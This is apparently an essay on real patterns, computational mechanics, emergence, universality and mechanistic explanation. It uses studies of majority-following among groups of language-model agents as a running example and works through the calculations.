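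Dennett's example is a set of six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which makes five black bars. It also misprinted some dots, more in some pictures than in others. A bit map lists every dot and takes 900 bits for any picture. A description that gives the five bars and lists the misprinted dots can be much shorter. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 900 dots, so a picture with nine misprints takes 90 bits plus a short statement of the pattern.

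If a quarter of the dots are misprints, listing all 225 of them takes 2,250 bits, more than the 900 bits of the bit map. A more efficient code needs only 730 bits for the picture, because each dot carries about 0.81 bits of information on average. If half the dots are misprints, knowing about the bars saves nothing. One of Dennett's pictures looks like pure noise for this reason, and he is reluctant to say that it contains an invisible pattern, even though the same program printed it.

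Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anybody can find that description. Giving a picture a short name such as "F" does not count as a shorter description, because a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 black or white dots needs names 900 bits long.

### Gliders instead of cells

People often prefer a quick prediction that is usually right to an exact description. In the Game of Life, applying the rule to every cell always gives the right answer, but someone who recognises a glider can say at once that in 400 steps it will be 100 cells further along its diagonal. The prediction will be wrong if the glider hits debris on the way.

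Predicting from patterns saves more work as the patterns get larger. Dennett describes a chess computer built from gliders and other Game of Life patterns. It would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. We could predict its next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or we could ask what a good chess player would do. The second method takes moments, but it fails if the program plays badly or a stray glider breaks the machine.

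Dennett compares this to betting. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. Both can get rich, and Jones may earn more by placing more bets in the same time. By contrast, Dennett says that people have got rich by selling the patterns in astrology but never by betting on them.

A short description can be slow to use, however. The shortest description of a grid's whole history may be its starting pattern and the rule, with no mention of gliders. But as Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) point out in *Computational Mechanics*, a short program can need unlimited time and memory to produce its output. The bars therefore pass Dennett's test because they shorten the description, while the case for gliders depends on how much calculation they save. Dennett treats high-level models as compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour, but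 *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work complicates this view.

### Ladyman and Ross's stricter version

A log can contain patterns that are redundant with each other. Suppose agent 7 always posts the first message of the day, and the first message of the day always carries agent 7's signature. We can use either fact to shorten a description of the log, but once we have used one, the other doesn't shorten it further.

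James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed in 2007 that a pattern counts as real only if leaving it out would make our description of the world incomplete. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez support this aim but argue that Ladyman and Ross's definition includes redundant patterns. Suñé and Martínez instead use conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs one string when given another as input. If having string T as input makes the shortest program for string S shorter, T carries information about S.

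Suñé and Martínez also point out that a pattern need not account for all of the data. Geneticists study CpG islands, stretches of DNA in which the base C is followed by G unusually often. Nobody could reconstruct a genome from the positions of these islands, but they are still an important pattern in it.

### Causal states

Dennett gives no method for finding the best pattern. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced one in 1989, called computational mechanics. It treats the data as a sample from a process that could have produced other sequences with definite probabilities. This changes which data count as complex. A list of a million coin tosses has no short description, but the process that produced it is very simple.

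The method starts by cutting the sequence into a past and a future. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if every possible future, however long, has the same probability after one as after the other. The causal state contains everything about the past that helps predict the future, so we can discard the rest.

Next, we link the states. For each state, we write down the probability of each possible next symbol and the state that symbol leads to. The current state and the next symbol always determine the next state. The resulting diagram is called an ε-machine (epsilon-machine).

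Finally, we compute two numbers. If the process spends a share p(i) of its time in state i, the statistical complexity is

C = −Σᵢ p(i) × log₂ p(i)

This is the average amount of memory, in bits, that we need to keep track of the state. The entropy rate h is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains when we know the state:

h = −Σᵢ p(i) × Σₛ P(s|i) × log₂ P(s|i)

where P(s|i) is the probability of symbol s in state i.

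### The golden mean process

The golden mean process produces 0s and 1s but never two 0s in a row, so a 0 is always followed by a 1. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There are 2 allowed strings of length one, 3 of length two, then 5, 8 and 13, and the ratio of each count to the one before it approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618.

Only the last symbol matters for prediction, so there are two causal states. Call them A, after a 1, and B, after a 0.

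| State | Next symbol | Probability | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | A |
| A | 0 | 1/2 | B |
| B | 1 | 1 | A |

The process reaches B only from A, and only half the time, so p(B) = p(A)/2. Since the two shares add up to 1, p(A) = 2/3 and p(B) = 1/3. Therefore

C = (2/3) × log₂(3/2) + (1/3) × log₂ 3 = 0.918 bits

h = (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 = 2/3 bit per symbol

The excess entropy is the amount of information the past provides about the future. When only the last symbol matters for prediction and each symbol has its own causal state, as in this process, the excess entropy is C − h, or 0.252 bits. We therefore have to remember 0.918 bits about the past to gain 0.252 bits of information about the future.

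| Process | Causal states | Complexity (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Excess entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict alternation of 0 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Golden mean | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.252 |

The coin is the most random of the three and the least complex, because its past is useless for predicting its future.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no grouping of pasts predicts better than the causal states, and that any grouping that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory. They also prove that the causal states are the only grouping that is both the most accurate and the simplest, apart from differences over pasts with zero probability. The process therefore determines the causal states once we have chosen what to record.

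### Emergence as more efficient prediction

In an online notebook, Shalizi defines one set of variables as emerging from another if it is a function of the other and we can predict it more efficiently than the other. The first condition is supervenience again, since Shalizi argues that "supervenes on" means the same as "is a function of". In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore propose measuring the efficiency of prediction as excess entropy divided by statistical complexity, which is the amount of information about the future gained per bit of memory.

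Suppose each line of a log contains two independent entries, a flag that alternates between on and off and a digit from the golden mean process. Their complexities add up to 1.918 bits and their excess entropies to 1.252 bits, so the efficiency of the whole log is 0.65. The efficiency is 1 if we keep only the flag and 0.27 if we keep only the digit, so only the flag emerges from the log.

This definition is clear and measurable, and Shalizi reports proving that thermodynamics emerges in this sense from the statistical mechanics of a simple ideal gas. But a system might meet the definition because of a single program. The definition requires a macro variable to be a function of the whole system, and the state of one component qualifies. To capture what people usually mean by emergence, we would have to add that the variable belongs to the group rather than to one component.

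### When a macro level is closed

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask when we can ignore the micro level altogether. They start with ordinary software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the behaviour of particular electrons.

Let X be the micro process and Z a macro process that is a function of it. We can build two machines to predict Z. One groups the pasts of Z itself. The other groups the pasts of X, so it can use any micro detail that helps. Z is informationally closed if the micro past adds nothing:

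I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Z is causally closed if the states of the two machines match one to one. Rosas and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent. If Z depends only on the present micro state, these conditions also imply computational closure, which means we can obtain Z's own machine by merging states of the machine for X. Computational closure does not imply the other two conditions.

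Their example is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, we pick one molecule at random and move it to the other chamber with probability q. With 40 molecules there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible arrangements, but only 41 possible counts for the first chamber. If q is 1/2 and the first chamber holds 30 molecules, the count falls with probability 30/40 × 1/2 = 0.375, rises with probability 0.125, and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities are the same whichever 30 molecules are in the chamber. The count is therefore closed, and choosing which individual molecules go in each chamber gives no additional control over its future.

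Now suppose one molecule is sluggish and moves only a quarter of the time when picked. The probability that the count falls is 0.369 if that molecule is in the first chamber, but still 0.375 if it is in the second. The history of the count gives only weak hints about where the molecule is, so knowing its location improves predictions slightly, and the count is no longer exactly closed. We could ignore such a small difference for most purposes, but we would be deciding how much error to accept.

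Closure alone does not make a level interesting. A stream of pure noise is closed, because nothing in the system's past helps predict it. Rosas and colleagues classify such levels as trivial, since the machines that describe them have only one state. They also warn that closure guarantees control only if the micro description includes everything relevant. A log that leaves out a hidden scheduler, like the one behind the two programs' displays, may allow prediction without control.

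### Applying this to a message log

Suppose a group of agents writes to a shared log, and we code each message as 0 if it is a question and 1 otherwise. If the agents always answer a question before anyone asks another, and otherwise ask questions half the time, the coded log is a golden mean process. Its two causal states are "a question is unanswered" and "no question is unanswered". Each state is a class of histories of the log, not a state of a single agent, and it may correspond to many different combinations of weights, notes and memories.

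The states depend on how we encode the messages. If we also record who sent each message, we may find that some agents answer faster than others, and the machine will need more states. If we record only that a message arrived, every line is the same and the complexity is zero.

The amount of data we need rises quickly with detail. Suppose a thousand messages include 333 questions, none of them followed directly by another question. The true rate at which a question follows a question could still be as high as about 0.9 percent (at 95 percent confidence). With ten kinds of message and a memory of five messages, there are 100,000 possible recent histories, and seeing each of them 100 times would take at least ten million messages. Shalizi and Moore note that some methods converge on the correct causal states given enough data, under mild assumptions. But Rosas and colleagues call the difficulty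 of estimating large machines the main obstacle to using their theory on real systems.

The standard theory also assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time. Suppose the agents follow the golden mean rule for half of the log and then, after a software update, ask questions at random half the time. Before the update, 0 percent of questions are followed by another question, and after it, 50 percent are. Over the whole log, the figure is 30 percent, which is wrong for both periods.

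Shalizi and Moore relax this assumption a little. The causal states remain the same even if some pasts become more common, as long as a given past always gives the same probabilities for the future. Learning agents can violate this weaker condition too, because an agent that has changed its policy may reply differently to the same ten messages. We could add the policy to the recorded state, as with the Q-tables of the pricing programs, but this requires access to the agents. We could instead estimate a new machine for each period, but this leaves less data for each machine.

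### What the observer chooses

The central dispute about real patterns is whether they are at least partly the observer's own. Critics can argue that they are, because the observer chooses which variables to record and how much error to tolerate.

Realists say the patterns exist whether or not anyone looks for them. Dennett attributes an especially demanding realism to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in people's behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. Instrumentalists treat patterns as useful tools and see no further question about whether they are real.

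On the middle reading, observers can choose what to describe, for example by counting only questions, but not how well the resulting machine predicts. Shalizi and Moore defend such a view of the macro states of physics. They argue that if macro states only reflected our ignorance, an ice cube would melt because someone had become sufficiently ignorant of it. If macro states were purely objective, we would have to use a single level of description, yet physicists successfully describe the same fluid by its overall temperature and volume or by its local densities. On their account, we choose which observable quantities to start with, and the system determines which others we must add before the present state contains everything in the past that helps to predict them.

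In *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, Robertson and Prunkl (2023) similarly argue that thermodynamics is relative to an agent's resources, but that this does not make it subjective. Ladyman and Ross combine the other two readings. Suñé and Martínez interpret them as instrumentalists about individual objects, from chairs to electrons, but realists about what science describes.

Many differences between observers are harmless. A temperature in Fahrenheit does not contradict the same temperature in Celsius. Descriptions at different nested levels can also all be correct. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a walker who moves at random around a network of tightly connected communities. We can predict which community the walker will visit next without knowing the exact node, and if we care only about the size of the community, we can ignore which community it is.

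### Majority or leader?

Two descriptions can also conflict. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each have a theory of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well over many years, but their predictions sometimes differ, even about momentous decisions. Each theory is right in some of these cases, and there is no pattern in its successes that Brown or Jones could use to improve it. Dennett concludes that the two patterns can be equally real and that no deeper fact settles which one describes Ella's actual beliefs.

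We can construct a similar case with agents. A group votes yes or no on a proposal every round, and the two outcomes are equally common. We can read the group as doing either what most of its members want or what agent 1 wants. The majority and agent 1 agree in 80 percent of rounds, and the group always does what they want in those rounds. In the other 20 percent they disagree, and the group follows each of them half the time.

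| Reading | Rounds predicted correctly | Uncertainty left (bits per round) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 1 |
| The group follows the majority | 90% | 0.47 |
| The group follows agent 1 | 90% | 0.47 |
| Both, with even odds when they disagree | 90% | 0.20 |

The first two readings of the group, majority and leader, compress the record equally well but differ on whether the group is a democracy and which rounds are errors. The combined reading is right no more often, but it identifies the rounds in which the outcome is uncertain, which reduces the remaining uncertainty by more than half.

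The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later book by Dennett, noted that nobody had yet proved that the best predictive model is unique, so this kind of indeterminacy survived. Shalizi and Crutchfield then proved that it is. If both observers record what the majority and agent 1 want, the combined reading is the single best predictor. This weakens Dennett's conclusion when observers can compare their records. But the proof covers only predictors that use all the relevant information in the chosen record. An observer who prefers a simpler rule and accepts an error in every tenth round can still choose either of the first two readings.

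A realist of Fodor's kind would look for the rule inside the system. Suppose the program that coordinates the group tosses a coin each round to decide whether to count the votes or obey agent 1. Both rules are then in the code, and if the log also recorded the toss, we could predict every outcome. But if the agents reach their decisions through discussion, there may be no such rule in any program. The realist would then have to say that neither pattern is real. This standard is too strict, because each pattern correctly predicts the outcome in nine rounds out of ten.

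The instrumentalist can accept both readings but has trouble explaining why they work when others don't. If the outcome has nothing to do with the day of the week, a rule based on the weekday will be right half the time, whatever purpose someone has for it. The middle reading handles the case best because it treats the 90 percent as a fact about the group and the choice between the two simple rules as a matter of purpose. If the coin decides, someone who can change only agent 1's vote should use the leader reading, and someone who can change most of the other votes should use the majority reading. Each could change the outcome in about half of the rounds.

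## Minimal models and universality

Two groups of agents may run on different language models and still both settle on the option that most of their members support. Tracing how every agent came to its choice would explain both outcomes, but it might not explain why the difference between the models didn't matter. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, makes the same distinction for rainbows. The sizes and shapes of the drops in one shower may explain the bands of one rainbow. But the drops differ from shower to shower while the pattern of bands stays the same, and explaining each rainbow separately would arguably not explain why those differences don't affect the pattern.

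### A caricature of a fluid

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that a model that leaves out almost all of a system's detail can help answer the second kind of question. Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a relative of the Game of Life. Particles move along the lines of a hexagonal grid and follow simple rules when they meet. Real fluids contain no grid, and their molecules are nothing like these particles. Yet if we average the momentum over many grid points in a simulated pipe, it is greatest in the middle and falls towards the walls along a parabola, as it does in a real fluid flowing smoothly through a pipe.

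On most accounts, a model explains because it accurately represents some features of the real system, such as its main causes. Batterman and Rice call these common features accounts, and think they leave three questions open: why the behaviour requires the shared features, why all the other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share these features at all. Batterman and Rice hold that a minimal model explains because somebody has shown that the details it leaves out make no difference to the large-scale behaviour. For fluids, the remaining features are locality (particles affect only their neighbours), the conservation of quantities such as momentum, and symmetry.

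### Universality and renormalisation

Physicists speak of universality when systems with different components show the same large-scale behaviour. The standard example is the critical point of a fluid. Liquid water and its vapour can exist side by side in a closed vessel, but the difference between their densities shrinks as the temperature rises and disappears at 647 kelvin. For carbon dioxide this happens at 304 kelvin. Just below the critical temperature, both fluids follow the law

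density difference ∝ (distance from the critical temperature)ᵇ

with the same exponent b. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids as fractions of their critical values, and all eight fell on one curve. The magnetisation of a magnet vanishes in the same way when we heat it. Batterman lists exponents of 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.315 for a model of a three-dimensional magnet, which he counts as equal within experimental error. The exponent is 1/8 for a two-dimensional magnet, and 1/2 in mean-field theory, where every part responds to the average of all the others. It depends on the number of dimensions and on the symmetry of the system, but hardly on what the system is made of.

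Renormalisation explains why, in four steps:

1. Describe each system by how strongly its parts interact.
2. Group neighbouring parts into small blocks and replace each block with one new part that summarises it.
3. Work out how the new parts interact, and rescale the description so that it has the same form as before.
4. Repeat, and see where the description ends up.

A fixed point is a description that these steps no longer change. Systems that reach the same fixed point belong to the same universality class, and any details lost on the way are irrelevant to their large-scale behaviour.

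A simplified example shows how details disappear. Suppose each agent in a huge group votes yes with probability p, independently of the others. We put the agents into threes and let each trio cast the vote of its majority. A trio votes yes with probability

p′ = 3p² − 2p³

We then group the trios into threes, and so on. If p starts at 0.55, it rises to 0.575, 0.611 and 0.664, and reaches 0.98 after seven steps. If it starts at 0.7, it gets there sooner, but both groups approach the same fixed point, p = 1. At exactly 0.5 the probability never changes, but the slightest deviation grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step. A critical point corresponds to an unstable fixed point like this one, and exponents such as b come from the rates at which systems move away from it. (In real materials the parts are not independent, so physicists have to track how the interactions change as well.)

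Batterman regards stability as the key property. If a theorist starts with a model magnet in which only nearest neighbours interact and gradually adds an interaction between second-nearest neighbours, the critical temperature can change, but the form of the law near it does not. A theorist can thus turn a model of nickel into a model of iron without altering the critical behaviour. Universality therefore explains why water and carbon dioxide share an exponent, but not why water's critical temperature is 647 kelvin and carbon dioxide's is 304 kelvin.

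### Lange's objections

In 2015 the philosopher Marc Lange replied that this account is an example of the kind it rejects. If the lattice gas and water belong to the same universality class, renormalisation takes both to the same fixed point, and this shared feature seems to explain why they behave alike. Lange also pointed out that if belonging to the same class lets the lattice gas explain water, it should also let water explain the lattice gas, but scientists do not explain simple models by messy real systems. He also did not accept that an explanation has to answer Batterman and Rice's three questions. A symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody knows why the fluid has that symmetry.

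McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain, which is a pattern across many systems. Neither the lattice gas nor water explains the other, and without the renormalisation argument, the resemblance between them might be a mathematical coincidence. McKenna allows that reaching the same fixed point may count as a common feature. But on a common features account, the same thing determines both how accurate a model has to be and what makes it explanatory, while Batterman and Rice treat these as separate questions.

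I think this saves the account but makes the minimal model less important. If the lattice gas does not explain the flow of any particular fluid, the explanation lies in the argument that the details are irrelevant, and the model is one more example of the pattern. Lange still seems right about single systems, since shared features (locality, conservation and symmetry) explain why the water in a particular pipe flows as it does. The argument for irrelevance also shows that replacing the water with another fluid would not change the shape of the flow.

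In *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, Rice later made the narrower claim that scientists may use an idealised model to explain a real system when both are in the same universality class. He did not defend any particular theory of explanation, but offered the claim as an alternative to the view, common among mechanists, that idealised models explain by accurately representing the causes that make a difference.

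### Language-model agents as magnets

Physicists have long modeled opinions like the spins of atoms in a magnet, which point up or down. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as tracing large-scale regularities in society back to interactions between simple individuals. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025), a preprint first posted in 2024, applied this approach to agents running on ten language models.

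Each group began evenly split between two options, named k and z. At every step the experimenters picked one agent at random and showed it a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the option each supported. The prompt described the other agents as its friends and asked which opinion it wanted to support, without asking it to agree with anyone. The agents had no memory, and the list left out the chosen agent's own opinion. The experimenters kept swapping the two letters at random to cancel any preference for one of them.

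Let m be the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. A 60–40 split gives m = 0.2, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. De Marzo and colleagues found that an agent chose the first option with a probability close to

P(m) = (1/2)[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force. An agent with β = 0 picks either option with equal probability, and one with a very large β nearly always joins the majority. The same formula describes an atom's spin in the Curie–Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet in which every spin interacts with every other.

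Suppose 60 of 100 agents support the first option. If β is 0.8, an agent chooses that option with a probability of 57.9 percent, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 1.5, the probability is 64.6 percent, so the majority tends to grow. It stops changing, on average, when the probability equals its present share, which happens when

m = tanh(βm)

We can solve this equation by putting a value of m into the right-hand side and repeating with the result. For β = 0.8, a start of 0.5 gives 0.38, 0.29, 0.23 and eventually 0. For β = 1.5, a start of 0.2 gives 0.29, 0.41, 0.55 and eventually 0.86, a split of about 93 to 7. The threshold is β = 1, because tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm when m is small.

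### From a majority to unanimity

A split of 93 to 7 is not full agreement. An agent that sees a unanimous list still picks the other option with a probability of roughly e^(−2β), so in a group of N agents about N × e^(−2β) will be dissenting at any time. This number falls below one when

β > (1/2) ln N

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the random fluctuations. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time a group needs to reach unanimity grows only with the logarithm of its size above the threshold but exponentially below it, so large groups below the threshold practically never reach it.

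For most models β also fell as groups grew, and the critical group size is where β meets the rising threshold. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. With 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 runs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The experimenters also let groups split whenever they failed to agree, and a group of 150 Llama agents kept splitting until the fragments were small enough to be stable.

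The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities. Science Advances published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, and its abstract describes a universal form with one parameter. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports the same critical sizes and quotes De Marzo as saying that every model obeyed the law, although the preprint reported one exception. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so the critical sizes describe systems now several generations old.

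### Does a fitted curve show that details are irrelevant?

De Marzo and colleagues call the curve universal because the data from nine models coincide once we multiply each model's m by its β. In physics, universality means that systems with different components follow the same large-scale law, as water and carbon dioxide do despite their different molecules. This curve instead describes how a single agent responds to a list. The fit shows that nine kinds of component respond similarly, but it doesn't explain why they do.

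The shape of the curve remains unexplained. A language model chooses between two answers by giving each a score, and the formula that turns the scores into probabilities is itself a tanh curve in the difference between them. The law would follow if that difference were proportional to m. But the formula divides the difference by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, so raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 should have cut β to a fifth. De Marzo and colleagues saw no substantial change. Most of the variation in the agents' answers may come instead from the random names and order in the lists.

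We can still show that much of the detail is irrelevant to whether a majority forms, because the argument does not need the tanh curve. Let f(m) = 2P(m) − 1 for any smooth response that treats the two options alike. On average m changes in proportion to f(m) − m, so a small majority grows if the slope of f at zero is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less. Nothing else about the agents matters. Suppose also that f(m) is close to βm − cm³ for small m, with c positive. When β is slightly above 1, the majority then settles near

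m = √((β − 1)/c)

For tanh, c is about 1/3. The value of c depends on the agents, but the square root does not, and Batterman lists the same exponent, 1/2, for mean-field theory. This is the kind of argument Batterman and Rice ask for, since it covers a whole class of agents and identifies which of their differences are irrelevant.

A detail can be irrelevant to one macro property but matter to another. If agents each ask three randomly chosen peers and adopt the majority view, their response is the formula for trios, which in terms of m is f(m) = 1.5m − 0.5m³. Its slope at zero is 1.5, the same as that of a tanh curve with β = 1.5, so a small majority grows under either rule. But the agents that ask three peers become unanimous, while agents following the tanh curve stop at a split of about 93 to 7. The slope at an even split determines whether a majority forms, but whether everyone joins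 it depends on how an agent responds when nearly all the others agree.

The argument assumes that every agent sees the whole group, has no memory and treats the options alike, but real groups often do not meet these conditions. When De Marzo and colleagues named the options "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the tanh curve no longer fitted, even with the names swapped at random. Two of five prompt wordings also spoiled the fit for Llama 3 70B. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, report that interaction can magnify agents' biases, create new ones or overturn their preferences, and that these effects do not change in proportion to group size. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had agents on a network debate whether a ship remains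 the same ship once every part has been replaced. Opinions converged more easily when agents had many links to the opposing camp, and two language models behaved differently on comparable networks.

### Replacing agents with formulas

If most details of an agent are irrelevant, we should be able to replace it with something much simpler. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) asks a language model a few hundred to a few thousand questions, fits a formula with two to twelve parameters to the answers, and then simulates a society of any size on a laptop. The main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household is an agent that decides every month whether to work and how much to consume. Collecting 3,000 such decisions from a DeepSeek model cost 44 cents.

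The simplest substitute for the full population treats every agent as a copy of one average agent. Itkin uses the information available to each agent to predict how the substitute's error will change with the number of agents, N.

| What each agent sees | Error of the average-agent model |
|---|---|
| The same signal as everyone else | Falls as 1/√N |
| Its own inaccurate version of the signal | Falls as 1/√N, but stalls if the response is curved |
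| A signal shared only within its community | Stalls at a level that depends on the number of communities |
| Only its neighbours in a network | Depends on the structure of the network |

An error that falls as 1/√N halves whenever the number of agents quadruples, but the error of an average-agent model can stall. Suppose an agent works with probability 50, 80 or 90 percent when it believes inflation is 2, 4 or 6 percent, respectively. If half the agents believe inflation is 2 percent and half believe 6, then 70 percent of them work. The average belief is 4 percent, so the average-agent model predicts 80 percent, and adding more agents does not remove the 10-point difference.

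Itkin calculates the knee, the group size at which the error stops falling. For the decision of how much to consume, where DeepSeek's response was nearly a straight line, the knee was about 25,000 agents. For the decision whether to work, where the response levelled off, it was only 29, and the error did stay at 0.018 from 100 agents to 3,200. Two of Itkin's five advance predictions for the work decision failed. Itkin identified the curvature of the response as the cause only afterwards, but the calculated effect of this curvature matched the remaining error without further fitting.

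Itkin then repeated the test on 13 sets of decisions from models made by five companies. In 12 of them, the error fell when everyone saw the same signal and stalled when communities saw different ones, and a model that treated each community separately removed most of the error that remained. The knee ranged from about 140 agents to about 100,000. For the DeepSeek data, this method gives 140 where the formula gave 29, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. Nearly all the models thus share the general form of the error, but the knee depends on the model, much as fluids share an exponent but not a critical temperature.

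Details can also be irrelevant for a trivial reason. EconAgent reproduces Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. Itkin found an even stronger correlation, −0.998, when households toss a coin to decide whether to work, because the simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of workers. The Phillips curve, which links high unemployment to low wage inflation, does depend on the agents. With plainly worded prompts, its correlation changed from −0.43 to −0.73 when Itkin had the language model reason before answering.

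### Where the critical group size comes from

The tanh law gives a lasting majority in a group of any size when β is fixed above 1, so majorities can stop forming in large groups only if β falls below 1 as the group grows. Itkin gave De Marzo and colleagues' prompt to six models and found that agents always followed a strong majority, such as 75 to 25, however long the list was. But GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B followed narrow majorities less reliably as the list grew. When Itkin added the two totals to GPT-4o's prompt, its β stopped falling. β did not fall for two newer models, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, even without the totals.

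Itkin concludes that the critical size comes from how an agent turns a list of opinions into a count. De Marzo and colleagues had inferred that the social wording of the prompt was responsible, not a weakness in counting. When they asked models for the most frequent letter in a list, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on nearly balanced lists fell only from 84 percent with 51 letters to 80 percent with 501. Itkin likewise found that GPT-4o had no trouble with longer lists if asked only which opinion was more common. The results are compatible if a model can count when asked to, but does not do so reliably when asked to choose an opinion to support. Adding the totals also made the prompt a sentence longer, which Itkin did not control for. On either interpretation, the cause is a property of the individual agent, and we can measure it by showing lists to one agent, just as Ashery and colleagues traced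 their populations' preference for M to one agent's responses.

Itkin's critical size is the one at which β falls to 1 and a majority no longer forms, which is about 900 agents for GPT-4o and 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3. De Marzo and colleagues look for the size at which unanimity becomes unreachable, so their figures are not comparable with Itkin's. DeepSeek's β stayed near 1.9, so it has no critical size by Itkin's definition. But if it followed the tanh law exactly, groups of more than about 45 agents would practically never become unanimous, and very large ones would settle at a split of about 97 to 3. A β of 1.9 also implies that an agent follows a 75–25 majority only 87 percent of the time, whereas Itkin reports that agents always did. β alone may therefore not be enough to describe how an agent responds to both narrow and wide majorities.

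The minimal model explains why a majority forms among any agents that meet its conditions and have a β above 1. This explanation does not depend on what the individual agents are, just as Bedau's critical density of traffic causes a jam whichever cars are on the road. But the minimal model does not explain GPT-4o's value of β, or why that value falls as the list grows. Itkin suggests that GPT-4o spreads its attention too thinly over a long list. To test this, researchers would have to examine how the network processes the list.

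## Mechanistic explanation and where it runs out

A mechanistic explanation of how GPT-4o processes a list of opinions would identify the parts of the network responsible and how they interact. Since the 1990s, a group of philosophers called the new mechanists has argued that biologists usually mean this kind of explanation when they say they have explained something.

In one of the most cited definitions, from *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) describe a mechanism as entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and change the second cell's voltage. If we write a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation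 is incomplete if nobody can say what that activity is. Machamer and colleagues had molecular biology and neurobiology in mind, and left open whether the definition also fits cognitive or social mechanisms.

A mechanistic explanation is constitutive if it explains a system's behaviour by its working parts, their activities and their organisation, rather than by the events that led up to the behaviour. For example, a worm's touch neurons, its muscles and the connections between them explain how it backs away from a touch, while evolution explains why it has those neurons.

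### Taking a system apart

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how scientists discover mechanisms through decomposition and localisation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* classes as reverse engineering. Decomposition divides what a system does into simpler tasks, and localisation assigns each task to a part. The first attempt at localisation is often too simple. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner showed that juice pressed from yeast ferments sugar without living cells, and he credited a single substance, zymase. Biochemists later found a chain of about a dozen reactions, each with its own enzyme.

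These methods work best on systems that the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called "nearly decomposable" in 1962. In such a system, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short period and responds only to their overall state over a long one. Simon's example was a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions within them. Suppose temperature differences within a room halve every minute, while the difference between two rooms' average temperatures shrinks by 1 percent a minute. After ten minutes, a difference of 8 degrees within a room has fallen below a hundredth of a degree, but a difference of 10 degrees between the rooms is still about 9. We can therefore ignore the other room when studying one for a few minutes, and we can treat each room as having a single temperature when studying both over an hour.

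The two Amazon pricing programs do not form a nearly decomposable system, because each sets its price entirely by the other's. We could still analyze them together by multiplying their factors, since each rule was only one line. Such interdependence is a bigger problem when a system has too many parts to consider at once.

### Testing whether a part belongs

Many parts of a system contribute nothing to a particular activity. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for identifying those that do. A part of the system belongs to the mechanism for one of the system's activities if some change to the part changes the activity and some change to the activity changes the part. For example, a researcher might destroy a worm's touch neuron, ALML, and find that the worm no longer backs away from a tap on the head, then tap the head of an intact worm and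 see the neuron fire.

The test relies on interventions in Woodward's sense, which change one variable and affect a second only through that change. Critics objected that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way. The worm's backing away consists of what its neurons and muscles do, so anything that changes the behaviour of the whole already changes some of its parts. If the test did work, it would seem to show that a whole causes changes in its own parts, which Craver himself denies.

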